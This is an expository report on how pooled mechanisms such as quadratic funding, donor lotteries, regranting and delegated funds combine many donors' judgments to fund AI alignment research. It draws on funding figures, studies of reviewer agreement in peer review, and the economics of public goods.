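# Mechanisms for pooling many donors' judgments into alignment research funding

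## Why pool donors' judgments, and why is alignment research hard to fund well?

Alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the goals that people give them. The worry behind it, described in Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, is that an advanced system might pursue goals nobody gave it and hurt people in the process. Funders usually group this work with AI policy, security and training programmes under the name "AI safety". The sums below cover that wider field because published figures rarely separate out alignment.

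AI companies pay for much of the alignment research themselves. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that Anthropic keeps its safety research in-house because the work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Governments also fund some of the research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of more than £27 million whose backers include charities, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. Much of the remaining money comes from private donors, few of whom can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Pooling mechanisms let these donors combine their money and draw on the judgment of people who know more.

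*Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, describes how grantmakers decide on individual grants. A grantmaker first finds a proposal, often by seeking out founders, then judges how much good the project would do if it went well and whether these particular people could carry it out. Applicants supply much of the information and have reason to present themselves favourably, so the grantmaker also asks former colleagues and neutral experts. The grantmaker must also settle conditions, such as whether to fund the whole organisation or one project, and whether later money should depend on a milestone. Grantmakers make little use of formal cost-effectiveness calculations and rely mostly on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with peers and the results of similar grants. The guide draws on staff at Coefficient Giving, which is the field's largest funder, 80,000 Hours' main funder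 and the author's former employer. The guide is partly meant to recruit grantmakers, though this description of their methods is not very flattering.

### The money and who controls it

In 2017 donors gave about $9 million to AI safety, by 80,000 Hours' count. In 2025 Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, gave over $400 million on its own. Manifund's figures, last revised on 1 November 2026, are these:

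| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B | its own plan, for all catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250M | estimate; no public list of AI safety grants |
| Longview Philanthropy (adviser to large donors) | $60M | not known | $200M | target on a hiring page, since deleted |
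| Macroscopic | $30M | not known | $100M | stated ceiling, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not known | not known | $100M | target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | 88 | $64M | main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0 | $45M | its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M (estimate) | not known | $40M | private communication |
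| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M | estimate |
| BlueDot Impact (training organisation) | about $0 | about 0 | $11M | extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | not known | not known | $10M | estimate from a multi-year pledge |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M | extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund, formerly the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M | the old fund's remaining balance |

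Most of these numbers are approximate. Manifund describes many as best guesses, and some money is counted twice, for instance when the old Long-Term Future Fund spends its balance through Lightcone Commons. Coefficient's $409 million combines $324 million from its AI fund with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, and excludes any funding it has not published. Still, Coefficient clearly gave most of the money in the 2025 column, which adds up to about $566 million with the double counting included. Its share was 72 percent. Its share of the 2026 column is only 54 percent, but much of the other funders' total in that column consists of targets and estimates.

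Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons use different procedures, but together they draw heavily on two fortunes. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. SFF, long the vehicle for Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn's giving, recommended about $63 million in its 2026 main round, of which Tallinn is funding $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Both men are also contributing to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

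Smaller donors have fewer options. Coefficient is recruiting people who give more than $250,000 a year, Longview's private funds start at $100,000, and Lightcone Commons wants donors who might distribute $50,000 in a round. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund's predecessor, for which the bulletin mentions no minimum, together moved about $7 million in 2025, a little over 1 percent of the total.

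### Why the number of donors is rising

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) traces the possible sources of charitable money. The company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, although the company describes those pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable. About half of the staff take part in a donation scheme in which the company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. The news site TechCrunch estimated the employees' own pledges at about $23 billion.

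The employees matter most to anyone designing a pooling mechanism. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the workforce at 5,300. If half of them have pledged a total of $23 billion, the average is roughly $9 million each before the match, though the amounts surely vary widely. A person with a few million dollars to give cannot sensibly employ a team of grantmakers, but probably should not give it away on a hunch either.

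Little of this money has moved yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares are in donor-advised funds, which let donors take the tax deduction now and pick the charity later, with no yearly payout requirement. It is also unclear how much will go to alignment. Pollard found charities from global health to animal welfare preparing to ask for the money. Anthropic's announcement of the Public Benefit Fund gives labour-market disruption as an example of what the fund might tackle, and lists safety research among the things the company does itself. 80,000 Hours estimates that even a small fraction of the new giving would bring AI safety billions of dollars a year, but this relies on a forecast that Anthropic staff and the OpenAI Foundation will give $37 billion to $100 billion annually. As late as July 2026, the compiler of an earlier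 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that the big funders, apart from OpenAI's foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from new funders.

The new wealth also comes from an awkward source, the AI companies themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, pointed out that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their valuations, so a fall in their share prices would shrink the budgets of the people checking their products. The Astralis Foundation, which runs a pooled fund with more than a dozen donors, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This policy protects its independence but excludes the largest group of new donors.

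Judgment is already scarcer than money at Coefficient, the largest funder. Its grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that staff time limits how much they give. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its managing directors, expected a new AI grantmaker to move more than $30 million in their first year, money that would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year. Manifund counts about 140 full-time-equivalent staff, including operations staff, across the thirteen funders in its table.

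### Public goods, free riding and counterfactual value

Economists call something a public good when nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for catching deception in AI models comes close, because every developer can apply it and everyone who lives alongside the models is safer, whether or not they paid. Suppose such a method costs $20,000 to develop and is worth $50 to each of 1,000 people. The total benefit is $50,000, so the work is worth doing, but no single person would pay $20,000 for a benefit of $50. Each person does best by letting the others pay, which is called free riding, and if everyone does this, the method is never developed.

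Donors to alignment research mostly want to protect other people too, so the textbook story fits them only in part. But altruists face a version of the same problem. A donor who wants a project funded would rather someone else fund it, because her own money can then go elsewhere. She cares about counterfactual value, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If she gives $100,000 to a group that Coefficient was about to support, the group may be no better off. Her gift has in effect freed $100,000 in Coefficient's budget, and its value is that of whatever Coefficient does with the money. Donors who foresee this may hold back and wait for each other.

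80,000 Hours argues that other funders would step in less often than people assume, because many opportunities are hard to spot and a late grant can be worthless. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, gave the example of two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation and had other job offers; a slower decision would probably have lost them. The opposite risk is adverse selection. A project that is still looking for money may be one that several informed funders have already turned down for good reasons, and an outsider cannot easily tell it from one they overlooked.

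Evaluation also has the features of a public good. Working out whether a research group is any good takes weeks, but once one donor has done it and shared the result, every other donor can use it without repeating the work. A donor with $5,000 to give has no reason to spend those weeks, but a thousand such donors have $5 million between them and would all benefit from having someone do the evaluation once and do it properly. This is the basic case for pooling, and it would hold for many kinds of charity.

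### What sets alignment research apart

Alignment research is slow to show results. In August 2023 four people with grant budgets on Manifund gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Timaeus grew and later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which won a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* presents this as a success, and it is a striking example of spotting a group early. But the original grant took almost three years to look good, and it did so because of another funder's decision, which is weaker evidence than a research result. Manifund also chose the example itself, in an appeal for money.

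Timaeus also illustrates heavy-tailed outcomes, where a few grants may account for most of the total value. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund builds its approach on this idea. In *Our grantmaking process*, it accepts a high risk of failure wherever success could be very large, and compares itself to a venture capital firm. Such a portfolio is hard to assess from outside. If one grant in a hundred is a great success, a fund that makes 20 grants a year, as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2025, will have no great success in about four years out of five. Even with SFF's 88 grants, the chance of a year without one is about 41 percent.

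Experts also disagree about what would count as success. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* limits technical grants to work ambitious enough that it might apply even to systems far beyond human ability. By that standard, a careful study of current models has very little value if its findings will not carry over to their successors. A funder who expects progress to come through many such studies might rank it near the top. More money or time for evaluation would not settle this, because the two funders expect AI to develop differently.

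Some grants in this field may do harm, whereas in most charitable fields the worst a donor fears is waste. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that set off a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach. In 2026 SFF's organisers asked a panel of outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants because people disputed whether the good would outweigh the bad. That is a large number compared with the 115 grants the main round ended up recommending.

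The field is also small, so donors, evaluators and applicants often know each other. Lowe Lundin heads the Transformative AI Fund and is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which the fund's predecessor helped to finance. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. The issue came up in an early online discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, where a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund expected to have a more formal policy "by next round". A commenter there had noticed that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had recently supported had little or no online presence, so outsiders could hardly have judged those grants. The people who could judge them had worked or talked with the applicants, which also gave them a conflict of interest.

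### Four kinds of mechanism and three tests

In quadratic funding, large donors set aside a pool of money to match small gifts. Each project's total funding, including the match, is the square of the sum of the square roots of its individual gifts. A project with many small supporters therefore gets far more matching money than one that raises the same amount from a single person.

In a donor lottery, donors pool their gifts, and a random draw picks one donor to decide where all the money goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their gift. Only the winner needs to research where to give, and they have enough money to allocate to make that research worthwhile.

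Regranting gives several people their own budgets, from which each can make grants independently. Manifund's programme has given experts between $50,000 and $400,000 each, according to *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, its review of earlier grants.

A delegated pooled fund takes money from many donors and lets staff or a committee choose the grants. SFF and Lightcone Commons use a related but more elaborate mechanism called the S-process. Evaluators state how the value of an extra dollar to each project falls as its funding grows, and software uses these estimates to compute the grants.

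Three tests apply to every mechanism. The first is information aggregation, which is how well the mechanism combines what different people know into one decision about where money goes. That knowledge includes researchers' technical knowledge and what former colleagues know privately, and the test includes whether a well-informed minority can move money or only gets outvoted. The second is resistance to gaming, which is how little a participant can gain by misusing the rules. One person may pose as many donors to draw more matching money (a Sybil attack), several people may collude by coordinating their gifts, votes or scores to extract money the mechanism was not meant to give them, or an evaluator may overrate a friend. The third is the mechanism's record with real money: how much it moved, how fast and at what cost, which mistakes came to light, and what became of the people and projects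 it paid for.

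## When do many judgments beat one?

Pooling improves decisions only under certain conditions. The oldest statement of them is the jury theorem, published by the French mathematician Condorcet in 1785. The theorem applies when a group votes between two options, one of which is correct, and every member has the same chance, above one half, of picking it. The votes must also be independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority is then right more often than a single member, and its chance of error falls towards zero as the group grows. If each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent in a group of 101.

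By the same arithmetic, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right when each voter does worse than chance. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 25 percent of the time in a group of 11 and 2 percent in a group of 101. People who know nothing guess at random, so voters do worse than chance only when something misleads them. In alignment research, this could be a method that works impressively on current models but fails on the more capable ones it is meant for.

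Shared errors also limit how accurate a crowd can be. Suppose every evaluator relies on the same benchmark result, and one time in five that result is misleading and they all vote the wrong way. Their majority cannot be right more than 80 percent of the time, however many of them vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are in tension. In the benchmark example, the votes may be independent once the benchmark result is fixed, but the voters are no longer competent when that result misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups follows only from unjustified premises, but that the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable holds up.

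### What averaging removes

Funders more often average scores than count votes. Suppose each of n evaluators reports a project's true value plus an error. The errors average out to zero in the long run, each has variance s², and the errors of any two evaluators have correlation r. The error of the average then contains n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², all divided by n²:

variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

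Adding evaluators shrinks the second term but not the first. With independent errors (r = 0), ten evaluators leave 10 percent of a single evaluator's variance. With r = 0.5 they leave 0.5 + 0.05, or 55 percent, slightly more than the 50 percent that two independent evaluators would leave. Adding a thousand more of the same kind would lower this only to about 50 percent. One equally good outsider whose errors are independent of theirs would help far more. Giving the outsider a little over a third of the weight would lower the variance from 55 to about 35 percent.

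Alignment evaluators probably have a fairly high r, since their field is so small, though nobody seems to have measured it.

The formula also leaves out any bias that all evaluators share. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found such a bias when they randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 faculty members at a leading medical research university, creating 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. Averaging the judgments of more experts like these would have reduced random error but left this penalty in place.

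Averaging can also work against novel ideas even without any such bias. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) point out in *Choose Your Moments* that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, while funding agencies typically rank proposals by their average score. A project with scores of 9, 3 and 3 ranks below one with three 6s. That is the right outcome if the 9 was a mistake, but if the reviewer who gave it had spotted a rare great success, the funder misses it.

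### Small donors have little reason to investigate

Condorcet's voters have a fixed chance of being right, but donors can choose how much work to put in, and a small gift rarely justifies a proper evaluation. Donors have even less reason to investigate when a majority vote decides where the money goes, because one vote rarely changes the result. Not investigating may therefore be the right choice even for a donor who cares a great deal about AI risk, and economists call this rational ignorance.

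More participants can therefore mean less information per participant, and sometimes a worse decision. One person who investigates properly might be right 75 percent of the time, while 101 people who skim the project descriptions might each be right 51 percent of the time. Even if their errors were fully independent, the majority of the 101 would be right only about 58 percent of the time, and matching the one investigator would take more than 1,100 such people. Donor lotteries are one response to this problem.

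Some people, such as an applicant's former colleagues, already have useful knowledge and need no incentive to acquire it. Opening a decision to many people is a good way to find this knowledge, as long as the mechanism lets the few who have it direct more money than the many who don't.

### When expertise should count for more

If one specialist's errors have variance 1 and four generalists' errors have variance 4 each, all independent, a plain average of the five has variance 0.68, which is better than the specialist alone. The best weights are inversely proportional to each person's variance, so the specialist gets half the weight and each generalist an eighth, which lowers the variance to 0.5. If the generalists' variance were 16, the plain average would have variance 2.6, and the funder would do far better to ask only the specialist than to use that average.

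Unequal weights can also make the pooled judgment worse. If the funder in the first case mistakes a generalist for the specialist and gives her half the weight, the variance rises to 1.2. That increase over the plain average is about three times the reduction that correct weighting would have achieved. Weighting therefore helps when differences in skill are large and the funder knows who is more skilled. Weather forecasters' skill becomes clear within months, but alignment grants can take years to show results, so a funder has to judge skill largely by reputation. A mistaken reputation may itself be one of the errors that everyone shares.

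### What donors want and what they believe

All of this assumes that there is an objectively correct answer, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. A donor's gift may reflect a belief about such an answer, for instance that a certain research group will find a reliable way to detect deception in AI models. It may also reflect what she wants, such as more attention to surveillance than to runaway AI systems because she cares more about political freedom.

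A gift can express what a donor wants or what the donor believes will work, and the two call for different treatment. If a thousand people want something, that is a reason to provide it, and their wishes contain no error for averaging to remove. But the number of people who believe a technique will work counts for little unless they reached that belief separately and on some evidence. The size of a gift doesn't show whether it expresses a wish or a belief, and it also depends on how rich the donor is.

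Donors to alignment research mostly want similar things, above all to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. They disagree about where to give largely because they disagree about what will work, so a pooling mechanism should mainly be good at combining their beliefs.

### How far reviewers of research agree

Studies of scientific peer review offer the best evidence on how well experts judge research plans. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement among the reviewers about the applications' quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

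Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, about 26 scientists for each. They estimated that the average score of three reviewers, the usual number, has a reliability of 0.2, meaning that 20% of the variation in these averages comes from differences between the proposals. Raising the reliability to 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

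These two studies probably make reviewers look worse than they are, because NIH had eventually funded all the proposals in both, and good proposals are harder to tell from each other than from bad ones. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee showed this with 72 biomedical applications. A single reviewer's reliability was about 0.4 across the whole set, but among only the best-scoring applications it was often near zero and sometimes exactly zero.

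Newer studies cover complete pools of applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,267 applications to two British research councils. In machine learning, the field closest to alignment, *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) analyses public ratings of papers submitted to ICLR, a major conference. For each result, the last column of the table uses a standard formula to calculate how many independent reviewers are needed for their average to reach a reliability of 0.75, a common threshold for "good".

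| Study | What reviewers judged | Agreement between single reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH proposals, all eventually funded | about 0.08 (implied) | about 36 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72 biomedical applications | 0.37 to 0.43 | 4 to 6 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | applications to four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 8 to 14 |
| Thelwall and colleagues | 2,267 British applications | 0.24 | about 10 |
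| Arbuzov and colleagues | 40,458 papers for ICLR 2027 | 0.19 | about 13 |

The studies use somewhat different statistics, so small differences between the rows mean little. But two or three opinions give a funder mostly noise. Averaging removes this kind of noise, so the results give pooling some support. Correcting for differences in reviewers' harshness would have reduced disagreement in the Norwegian data by only about 1.5 percent.

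Expertise did not bring agreement either. Reviewers whom the Norwegian funders had picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed about 15 percent more than average. They may have noticed more to disagree about, or have received the hardest applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* describes a similar pattern. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81 to 82 percent of the time for weaker applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the time for the top ones, and more expert pairs agreed about as often as less expert pairs.

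*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* is an exception. It found very high agreement even between independent assessments of applications for European research fellowships and exchanges. This may be partly because the proposals were strong and nearly all got high marks. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest disagreements of the four and also the lowest reliability, because its scores were so close together that even small disagreements could change the ranking.

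### Agreement is not accuracy

Panels usually discuss proposals before deciding, which brings reviewers' scores closer together. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels reached 0.67, but agreement between different panels on the same applications was −0.05. Each panel had settled on its own view, so discussion seems to have turned independent errors into shared ones.

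Arbuzov and colleagues found something similar at ICLR. In 2025 the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after authors replied and reviewers conferred. They then simulated such score changes without giving the reviewers any new information about the papers. The correlation still rose, to 0.26, but the share of chosen papers that belonged among the best 32 percent fell from 61.3 to 57.7 percent. The simulation defines quality as whatever reviewers have in common, so a prejudice they all share would count as quality. Real discussions may also correct mistakes, but the public scores can't be used to check this. Still, a funder who wants the benefit of several judgments should collect the scores before the evaluators talk.

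AI evaluators could provide extra opinions cheaply. In the British study, the best language model's scores correlated at 0.19 with an individual human reviewer's, compared with 0.24 between two human reviewers. It was a small open model that ran inside the funder's secure system and saw only two sections of each application, so the result probably understates what the best models of late 2026 could do. But ten copies of one model would presumably share many errors, and so count for much less than ten separate reviewers.

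### Do the scores predict results?

Agreement among reviewers would matter less if their average score still identified the best research. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) examined 102,740 funded NIH grants with scores in the top 20 percent, where most funding decisions fall. The scores explained about 1 percent of the variation in how often other scientists cited the resulting papers. If NIH could have funded only half of these projects and had chosen them by score, it would have picked 58 percent of the more-cited half, compared with 50 percent by choosing at random. About 17 percent of the grants with the best possible score produced no citations.

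An earlier analysis of the full dataset of more than 130,000 grants found a more favourable result. A score one standard deviation worse went with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents, after adjusting for the applicant's publication record, previous grants and institution. Reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that was not in the applicants' CVs. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that both results could hold because panels can recognise the top 2 percent and the weak proposals, but their scores carry almost no information about those in between, where the cut-off usually falls. Fame may partly explain the success at the very top, since it attracts both good scores and citations.

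The earlier analysis is mildly encouraging for a field with heavy-tailed outcomes, where even a weak signal is worth paying for if it helps find the rare great successes. The average grant drew 291 citations and the median grant only 116, so a minority of projects accounted for much of the total. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent, a larger drop than for citations overall.

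Both analyses cover only grants that NIH funded, so neither can show whether the panels rejected better proposals. Citations are also a doubtful measure of alignment research, because researchers may cite a paper often for making AI products work better.

### Forum votes and prize judges

There is much less evidence on larger and less expert crowds. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker belonging to the FTX Foundation, ran a competition for project ideas that drew close to 1,000 submissions (Future Fund, 2022). Many people posted theirs on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers vote on comments. A commenter reported a "low correlation" between votes and awards, since none of the winners was among the 75 comments with the most votes.

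The commenter's own figures don't support so strong a description. Only three of the six winning ideas were on the commenter's list of public entries, a tiny sample, and they ranked roughly between 76th and 100th by votes. If most of the submissions were public, those ranks are still well above the middle. Of the nine honourable mentions posted publicly, eight were in the top 75 and four in the top 11. The votes were also a poor measure of opinion, because readers had to scroll through a very long page and early entries had more time to collect votes.

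Open Philanthropy's contest in the same year suggests the opposite. In the comments on *Cause Exploration Prizes*, the results announcement, an organiser of a tournament to predict the outcome reported that nine of the ten entries with the most votes had won something, compared with seven of the ten that the forecasters rated highest. However, each list included only two of the four main prizewinners. The judges mostly scored the entries blind and independently, so the votes are unlikely to have influenced them much. In both contests, though, the benchmark was the opinion of a small group of judges, and nobody has checked whether the ideas they chose were better than the ones the crowd preferred.

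## How does quadratic funding turn many small gifts into a budget?

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed quadratic funding for sponsors who want to pay for public goods but do not know which ones to choose. Vitalik Buterin created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Glen Weyl is an economist at Microsoft Research. If n donors give a project c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₙ, the project receives

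F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The gifts cover part of F, and the matching pool pays the rest. If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots of their gifts add up to 100. Squaring that sum gives $10,000, so the pool adds $9,900 to the donors' $100. If one donor gives $100, the square root is 10, so the project receives $100 and the pool pays nothing.

Multiplying out the square gives a match of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) for every pair of donors, as Pasquini (2020) explains in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*. The 100 donors form 4,950 pairs, and each pair of $1 gifts adds $2 to the match. Doubling every gift doubles a project's funding, but doubling the number of equal donors quadruples it. If the 100 donors split evenly between two projects, each project gets $2,500, and the total falls by half.

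### Why the rule gives the efficient amount

The case for this odd formula is a theorem about free riding. Suppose each donor cares only about their own benefit. Let Vᵢ(F) be the dollar value to donor i of a project with funding F, and let Vᵢ′(F) be the marginal value, which is the value to that donor of the next dollar of funding. Let S be the sum of the square roots of all the contributions, so that F = S².

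If donor i gives one more dollar, F rises by about S/√cᵢ dollars. The donor gains Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ from this and keeps giving for as long as the gain is more than the dollar it costs. The donor stops when the two are equal:

Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / S

The right-hand side is the donor's share of the sum of the square roots. These shares add up to one across all donors, so the donors' marginal values do too. The last dollar of funding therefore brings the donors a combined one dollar of benefit. This is the condition for the efficient level of a public good, because with less funding another dollar would bring more than a dollar of benefit, and with more funding the last dollar would bring less.

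Suppose 100 people each value a project with funding F at 2√F dollars, so the next dollar of funding is worth 1/√F dollars to each of them. Without matching, nobody gives more once the project has $1, because another dollar would then cost the giver more than it is worth to them. Under quadratic funding, each person gives $1 and the project gets $10,000. At that level, the next dollar is worth one cent to each person and one dollar to all of them together.

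The square root is essential to this. *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) compares a family of rules that raise each gift to some power, add up the results and apply the inverse power to the total. Powers above one half underfund projects, and powers below it overfund them.

The theorem assumes that donors act independently and in their own interest, that they know how much the others value the project, and that the pool can pay any match the formula calls for. Less prominently, it also assumes that projects don't affect one another's value, which is doubtful when two research groups pursue the same method, and that each additional dollar is worth less than the one before. A research group that needs $200,000 to hire anyone breaks this last condition, and donors may hold back for fear that the others won't give enough. Buterin and colleagues suggest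 letting donors withdraw their gifts until the project reaches its threshold.

The theorem also measures benefits by what people would pay for them, which *A Mild Critique of Quadratic Funding* (2019) treats as the argument's weak point. In the worked example, someone willing to pay ten times as much for the same benefit gives $100 instead of $1 and adds 10 instead of 1 to the sum of square roots. Buterin and colleagues set this aside by assuming that society has already distributed resources fairly. Alignment donors range from students to AI company employees with millions to give, so a rich donor with a mild interest can outweigh a student with a strong one. The rule still reduces this inequality, because without matching, the $100 gift would count 100 times as much as the $1 gift, rather than 10 times.

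### When the matching pool runs out

When n donors give equal amounts, their gifts cover only one nth of the project's funding. With ten donors, the matching pool pays the other 90 percent. Freitas (2023), in *Some thoughts on quadratic funding*, concludes from this that quadratic funding is mainly a way to learn how to spend money that a sponsor already has, and therefore expects it to do a poor job of persuading people to give more.

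No sponsor can pay matches that grow with the square of the number of donors. Pasquini studied two 2020 rounds, lasting 19 and 16 days, on Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software. In the main categories, the matches due exceeded the matching pool in less than four days.

Buterin and colleagues offer a version for limited pools that pays each project its gifts plus a fraction α of the full match. With α = 0.1, the project with 100 gifts of $1 would get $1,090, which is its $100 in gifts plus a tenth of the $9,900 match. But donors have less reason to give when the match is smaller. In the worked example, each person would give about 11 cents and the project would end up with $119. This is far more than the $1 it gets without matching, but far less than the efficient $10,000.

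Donors to a project with many supporters generally stop giving when the next dollar would bring them a combined benefit of about 1/α dollars, here about $10. This point is roughly the same for every such project, so moving money between them would gain little. Buterin and colleagues conclude that this version spends a limited pool about as well as possible. The result is only approximate, and Pasquini finds that the approximation gets worse when the pool is small compared with the full match or when patterns of support differ a lot between projects.

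Freitas points out that α is also hard to set in practice, because the sponsor would have to choose it before the round, without knowing how much people will give. A cautious choice leaves money unspent. Gitcoin instead calculates the full matches at the end and shrinks them all by the same proportion to fit the pool. Projects therefore compete, because any gift that draws more of the match to one project leaves less for the others. Freitas notes that nobody has shown this version to be efficient.

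Pasquini (2022), in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding*, tried to prove something similar for a rule that keeps the gifts for a later round and divides only the pool, in proportion to each project's F. The proof has a gap because it adds up conditions that hold only if every donor gives to every project, which no self-interested donor would do. The pool is fixed, so each of that donor's gifts would draw money away from the other projects they gave to.

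### When donors don't know what the others will give

Freitas and Maldonado show that the efficiency of quadratic funding depends heavily on donors knowing how much everyone else values a project. Buterin and colleagues had assumed that donors know this, but thought that their result did not depend heavily on it. If donors know their own value but only the odds of what the others' values might be, the rule gives the efficient amount only under very special conditions. The best gift usually depends on what other people give, so a donor who has to guess will often give too much or too little.

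The worked example is one of the special cases. Each person's best gift is $1 whatever the others give, because doubling a project's funding cuts the value of the next dollar by 29 percent. Guessing wrong about others' gifts therefore does no harm. If the value fell faster, donors would want to give less when others gave more, and if it fell more slowly, they would want to give more.

Freitas and Maldonado simulated groups of up to 200 donors, each equally likely to value the project at a standard amount or at twice that. They compared quadratic funding with a planner who knows only these odds and sets one fixed budget. When doubling the funding cut the value of the next dollar by 16 percent, quadratic funding's losses in large groups were about a quarter of the planner's. When doubling cut the value by half, the losses were about equal. When doubling cut it by 65 percent, quadratic funding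 lost nearly four times as much as the planner in a group of 200, although its losses in dollars shrank as the group grew.

Nobody knows which of these cases describes alignment research. Freitas and Maldonado suggest that organisers could find out by watching whether donors change their gifts when others give more.

Even with full information, the calculation may be too hard for most people. Freitas gives the example of 1,000 donors who each give $1 to a project, which then receives $1 million. If one of them gives $2 instead, the project gets over $800 more. To reach the efficient outcome, every donor has to account for such effects, and each change by one donor alters the best gift for all the others. Freitas expects people to give what feels right and hope for a nice match, and the theorem does not apply to donors who do this. Showing the expected match during the round, as Buterin and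 colleagues propose, would help somewhat.

### Donors who already count everyone's benefit

Self-interest may be the least realistic of the three main assumptions for alignment research. In the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview *Vitalik Buterin on effective altruism, better ways to fund public goods*, Wiblin and Harris (2019) point out that a selfish person has no reason to work on preventing a global catastrophe, because nearly all of the benefit would go to others. The same is true of giving money, so donors are probably not selfish, at least when they give.

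Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding with an unlimited pool gives a project too much if even one donor cares at all about another person who benefits. Altruistic donors count other people's benefits when deciding how much to give. The donors' marginal values still add up to one, but this sum counts some people's benefits more than once, so the true total is below one.

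The table applies this to the worked example. The last column gives the total value of the next dollar to all 100 people, which should be $1.

| What each donor counts | Matching | Average gift | Project receives | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own benefit only | none | $0.01 | $1 | $100 |
| Own benefit only | quadratic, unlimited pool | $1 | $10,000 | $1 |
| Own benefit only | quadratic, α = 0.1 | $0.11 | $119 | $9.17 |
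| Own benefit, plus 1 percent of each other person's | quadratic, unlimited pool | $3.96 | $39,601 | $0.50 |
| Everyone's benefit equally | quadratic, unlimited pool | $10,000 | $100 million | $0.01 |
| Everyone's benefit equally | none | $100 | $10,000 | $1 |

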